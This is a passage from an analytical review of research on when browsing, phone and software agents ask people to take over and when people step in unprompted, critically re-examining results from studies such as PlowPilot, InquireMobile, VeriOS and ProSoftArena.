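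Mozannar and colleagues also used their simulated-user test, in which a language model plays the person, to measure how much help improved the agents' results. The 162 questions came from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that may require browsing, reading files or writing code. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model for many of these tasks. The other also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

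| Who helped | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests per task, when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | – | – |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Simulated user with a written plan for the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The researchers describe the last row as a 71% improvement from lightweight help. The agent asked for help in one task out of ten, but the simulated user also commented on its plan before the work began and supplied an answer whenever Magentic-UI finished without one. The improvement may therefore not come from the agent's requests alone. The user with the written plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, nearly twice as many as those in which the agent asked for help.

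The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% is about 35 more completed tasks, and the agent asked for help in about 16. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, more than half of the gain must have come from comments on the plan or from the user's own answers. With the stronger model, the agent completed about 20 more tasks but asked for help in only seven. The test therefore shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, but not that the agent asked at the right moments.

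The simulated user also had too much information, because its written plans often contained the answer. Despite careful instructions, it revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself.

Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower limit on the value of human help, because a real person can step in at any time without being asked. But a real person may be away when the request arrives, and rarely has a correct plan to consult. The researchers suggest that simulated users could help developers choose the wording of the instruction. They didn't compare wordings, so there is no evidence yet that "ask only after failing" works better than, say, "ask whenever the request allows two answers".

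### Learning from past takeovers

Huq and colleagues tried to predict from data when a person would step in. At each step of a CowCorpus task, their model receives the steps so far, a picture and text outline of the current page, and the agent's proposed action, and outputs a decision to ask the user or continue. The correct decision is to ask if the volunteer stepped in at that point in the original session, and otherwise to continue.

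Fine-tuning two open models on 1,247 steps raised their accuracy on another 251 steps from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma 27B and from 18.3% to 81.7% for the smaller LLaVA 8B. The headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is the gain in percentage points.

The 85.3% figure is the same as the score of a model that never asks. About 37 of the 251 test steps were takeovers, so that model is right on the other 214. A model that always asks catches all 37 takeovers but interrupts the user needlessly 214 times. The table gives the approximate number of steps for each model, calculated from the published percentages.

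| Model | Times it asked | Useful requests | Needless requests | Missed takeovers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 251 | 37 | 214 | 0 | 14.7% |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 85.3% |
| Gemma, untrained | 222 | 34 | 188 | 3 | 23.9% |
| Gemma, trained | 16 | 8 | 8 | 29 | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 36 | 29 | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 12 | 55 | 25 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 59 | 21 | 68.1% |

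Untrained Gemma asked at almost every step, so most of its gain came from learning to ask less often. LLaVA's gain may be even less meaningful. Before training, it chose to continue on only about 54 steps, yet it caught none of the 37 takeovers. If it had asked on all the other steps, it would have caught most of the takeovers, so it was probably giving answers that fitted neither option. Part of its improvement would then have come from learning to answer in the required form.

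Trained Gemma learned something about when to ask for a takeover. Half of its 16 requests came at a step where the volunteer had taken over, compared with about one in seven for requests made at random. But it missed 29 of the 37 takeovers. Someone using an agent with this model would still have to watch it, so its requests can't yet replace takeovers the person starts.

Whether trained Gemma is the best model in the comparison depends on how much a missed request matters compared with a needless one. With two examples and a chance to reason first, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 95 requests, of which 21 were useful. That is 13 more useful requests than trained Gemma made, but also 66 more needless ones. Gemini's approach is better if one more useful request outweighs about five needless interruptions. That may well be true for a purchase, but hardly for looking up the weather.

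The data also limit what any model can learn from them. When a volunteer missed a mistake and didn't take over, the model learns to continue. It also learns to ask for a takeover at moments when people stepped in out of impatience or curiosity. Some of the requests counted as needless in the table may have come at real mistakes that nobody noticed.

Huq and colleagues also trained separate versions of LLaVA for the user groups they had found. Each version generally did best on its own group, but for people who step in late and keep control, the hands-on version worked better than their own. Their version had only 11 takeover steps to learn from. A company that wants an agent to learn one person's habits would have the same problem if that person seldom takes over.

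### A timing score that doesn't match its formula

Because accuracy rewards silence, Huq and colleagues introduced another measure, the Perfect Timing Score. For each real takeover, the model earns 1 point if it asked at exactly that step. It loses points for each needless request before that step, and a request far from the takeover costs more than one just before it. The published formula is

score = σ(c − 0.2 × Σd²) ÷ σ(1)

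where c is 1 if the model asked at the right step and 0 if it didn't, and d is the distance in steps of each earlier needless request. The symbol σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by σ(1), about 0.731, gives a perfectly timed request a score of 1.

If a model makes an unnecessary request two steps before the takeover and another at the right step, the sum inside is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, and the score is about 0.75.

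A model that never asks has c = 0 and no needless requests, so the sum inside σ is 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the formula as printed gives it a score of 0.5 ÷ 0.731, or about 0.68. But Huq and colleagues report a score of 0 for never asking, and their best result, 0.303 for trained Gemma, is less than half of that 0.68.

The published scores probably come from a different rule than the one in the paper, such as giving zero for every missed takeover. That would be a sensible rule, but anyone reusing the score should check which rule the evaluation code applies.

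Even a corrected formula would count only needless requests that come before a takeover, so it would not penalize a request after the last takeover. Apparently it also would not penalize a request in a task where the person never took over, which is where people would find it most irritating. The difference between trained Gemma (0.303) and Claude Sonnet 4 without training (0.293) is also too small to mean much with 37 takeover steps.

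### What PlowPilot's users thought

Huq and colleagues built the predictions into PlowPilot, a new version of their browser extension CowPilot. Both use the same agent, but CowPilot showed the user every step, while PlowPilot prompts the user only when the model predicts a takeover.

Sixteen people rated PlowPilot. Four were from the original group of 20 volunteers, all of whom were invited back, and the other 12 had previously used neither PlowPilot nor CowPilot. Averaged over six questions, their ratings were 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. The average rating for having finished faster than they would have alone rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7, and PlowPilot averaged 5.75 for not interrupting people unnecessarily.

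Only four people could compare the two versions, so most of the rise is a difference between two groups. The earlier average of 4.05 is possible with 20 people answering on a seven-point scale but not with four, so the baseline apparently includes the 16 volunteers who didn't return. The four who returned may have been the ones who liked the tool.

The researchers justify pooling the 16 by reporting that the newcomers' ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the four returning volunteers. A test with four people in one group could detect only a very large difference. On two of the six questions, they report only that p was above 0.01, so those differences may have been significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

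OpenTrain, a site that rates research papers, quotes the same paper's abstract with a rise of 26.5%, so the figure seems to have changed between versions.

The larger problem is that PlowPilot both asked at predicted moments and spared people from reviewing every step, yet Huq and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the predictions. People might have been just as pleased with a version that never asked, or one that asked equally often at random, but the study tested neither. It also reports no success rates for PlowPilot, so people may have enjoyed the agent more while catching fewer of its mistakes.

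### Training the agent itself to ask

PlowPilot leaves the agent unchanged and adds a model that decides when to interrupt. Two other projects trained the agent to make requests itself, as one of its actions.

Ai and colleagues gave a small phone agent an action called "call_user" alongside clicking, swiping and typing. The agent first learned to imitate annotated examples, including 975 screens that needed a person. It then practised by trial and error, with rewards for choosing the right type of action and the right target. When the right action was to ask the user, the reward depended on how closely its question matched a reference question.

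The test used 190 instructions in Chinese and English, each written so that the agent would need a person. Some led to an app that wasn't signed in, some involved a payment or deleting a file, and some were vague, such as "One of my socks is torn."

| Agent | Asked correctly at the right time | Completed the task | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from any other agent | 5.8% | 6.3% | 1.80 |
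| InquireMobile, imitation only | 27.9% | 2.15% | 1.45 |
| InquireMobile, practice only | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.45 |
| InquireMobile, both stages | 52.6% | 7.9% | 2.25 |

Ai and colleagues found that an agent trained only in the imitation stage often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to go ahead. The practice stage corrected this, and the agent trained in both stages asked at the right moment nearly twice as often.

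The full agent still failed most tasks, though. It asked correctly in about 100 of the 190 tasks but completed only about 15, so in at least 85 it asked at the right time and failed anyway. This would annoy a user who had stopped what they were doing to answer a sensible question. The satisfaction scores came from about 200 people in stations, schools and shopping malls, and even the best average was below the middle of the scale.

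Every test instruction required a person's help, so the test can't measure how often the agent would interrupt someone during a task it could do alone. Ai and colleagues identified the needless requests by reading through the runs, but they don't report how many there were.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, made a broader test from 622 screenshots of phones, tablets, computers and websites. About 60% showed one of four situations in which an agent should ask: something has gone wrong on the device, the action is sensitive, the request lacks information, or several options fit the request. The rest were ordinary screens.

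Existing agents put between 46.5% and 61.0% of the test screens into the right category. These scores are weaker than they look, because an agent that called every screen normal would have scored 43.9%. That baseline assumes a test set of 187 screens, 82 of them normal, which fits the published percentages. After training, the smaller of two VeriOS agents reached 80.2%.

The researchers also measured how often agents took the right action. Trained agents could ask a question first and use the answer.

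| Type of screen | Screens in the test | Best untrained agent | Larger VeriOS agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several options fit | 42 | 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Information missing | 14 | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Something wrong on the device | 22 | 59.1% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 81.5% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 82 | 72.0% | 70.1% |

The biggest gain is on screens where the request leaves out information the agent needs, such as the day someone wants to travel, which the agent can only guess if it doesn't ask. Untrained agents' high score on sensitive actions is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent that grants an app access to someone's location without asking probably still counts as correct if the prepared answer for that screen was yes.

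Asking also only helps if the agent can use the reply. When Wu and colleagues added correct questions and answers to the instructions of untrained models, the models' performance on normal screens stayed the same or fell. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 37.8% to 30.5%, while much larger ones hardly changed. Splitting the work between one model that decided when to ask and another that acted had no clear benefit, since performance rose slightly at one model size and fell slightly at the other.

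Some agents give each action a confidence score and hand control to the user when the score is low. Wu and colleagues object that the user gets no explanation and has to operate the device. Their VeriOS agent instead asks the user a question and does the clicking itself after the user answers. This works well for a pop-up or a choice between hotels, but it is the wrong design for a login, because the user would have to put the password in the chat.

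Both agents learned from screens when to ask the person to step in, and VeriOS was tested on single screenshots with prepared answers. One screenshot can't show that an agent has pressed the same button six times. No user had to put up with the requests over a whole task, either.

### Both kinds in one test

*ProSoftArena* (2026) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of takeover. It is a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional software such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD, and the study tested help from a person on tasks in VSCode, a code editor.

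In one condition, a human expert watched the agent and could take control whenever it made a serious error, went off course or was about to do something irreversible, then hand control back. In another, the agent had an extra action for requesting help, and it had to state why it was asking and what it needed. The expert carried out the request, and the agent continued. Both conditions involved takeovers because the expert performed steps rather than just answering in a chat.

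| Agent and tasks | Success alone | Success when the agent could ask | Success when the expert could step in | Requests per task | Expert takeovers per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single operations | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, longer tasks | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, single operations | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, longer tasks | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 0.2 | 3.9 |

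The expert's unprompted takeovers raised success greatly, while giving the agents the option to ask for help had almost no effect. That option doesn't help an agent that doesn't recognise its own failure, and neither agent asked for help on any of the single operations, though GPT-5 failed more than four in ten of them and Qwen2.5-VL six in ten.

The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 18 single operations and 15 longer tasks, so each model gained one task when the agent asked for a takeover. On the longer tasks, GPT-5 gained seven and Qwen2.5-VL gained nine when the person stepped in, which chance is unlikely to explain.

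The comparison also favours the expert, who was watching closely, knew the software and could correct as much as they liked. Volunteers in the browsing-agent studies missed mistakes that this expert would presumably have caught. A perfect score on single operations mainly shows that the expert could do those operations.

The researchers also did not count the time experts spent watching. On the longer tasks with GPT-5, the expert worked for an average of 47.5 seconds, and the agent needed 19.8 steps instead of 34.2. Across all 13 programs in the benchmark, people took an average of 83.1 seconds to do a task at this level by themselves. With watching time included, an expert might well have finished sooner without the agent. By contrast, GPT-5's requests took 2.7 seconds of the expert's time per task, and the expert could in principle have done something else in the meantime. Each request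 took little time, but these agents made very few of them.

### What is known about real users

Data from ordinary use come from a different type of agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including many with Claude Code, a coding agent. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, Claude Code asked for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

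That is almost the reverse of what happened in *ProSoftArena*, where, on the longer tasks, the expert stepped in about ten times as often as GPT-5 asked for help. The agents, tasks and people were different, and an expert hired to catch errors will interrupt more than a programmer with other work to do. The contrast also suggests that some agents seldom ask because of how their developers built them, and that this can change.

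According to the wiki's notes, the interruption rate rose from 5% after around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Newcomers approved each action and rarely interrupted, while experienced users let the agent run and stepped in when they saw a reason. If browsing agents follow the same pattern, a rise in user-initiated takeovers might reflect users' growing skill rather than a worse agent.

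Coding differs from browsing because a programmer can usually inspect the agent's changes afterwards and reverse them, while an order or a message can't always be taken back. In addition, the requests in Claude Code were for clarification, so they don't show how people respond when an agent asks them to take control.

*Human Tool* (2026) tested requests with real participants, though not in a browser. It compared an ordinary AI tool with an agent that called on people at decision points, for instance to learn their preferences or get authorisation. Participants rated the agent that asked as easier to use, giving it 70.9 out of 100 against 58.2 for the ordinary tool in one task, and 79.8 against 60.2 in the other. They also said it made better use of what they knew. These results favour asking, at least when only the person can answer the question.

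For browsing agents, PlowPilot comes closest to a comparison with real users, but only four people used both versions, and the researchers collected opinions rather than data on takeovers. Shome and colleagues studied Operator and Manus, which allow both kinds of takeover, but didn't count either.

No published study seems to have compared how ordinary people do the same errands on real websites with an agent that asks them to take over, one that leaves it to them to step in, and one that does both. Such a study would have to include people who are busy with something else, because user-initiated takeovers work best when the person is watching. It would also need a way to count the times a takeover was needed but didn't happen, since neither the agent nor the person will report them. Researchers could do this by planting known mistakes in the agent's work, as the Sidekick experiment did with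 its spreadsheet.
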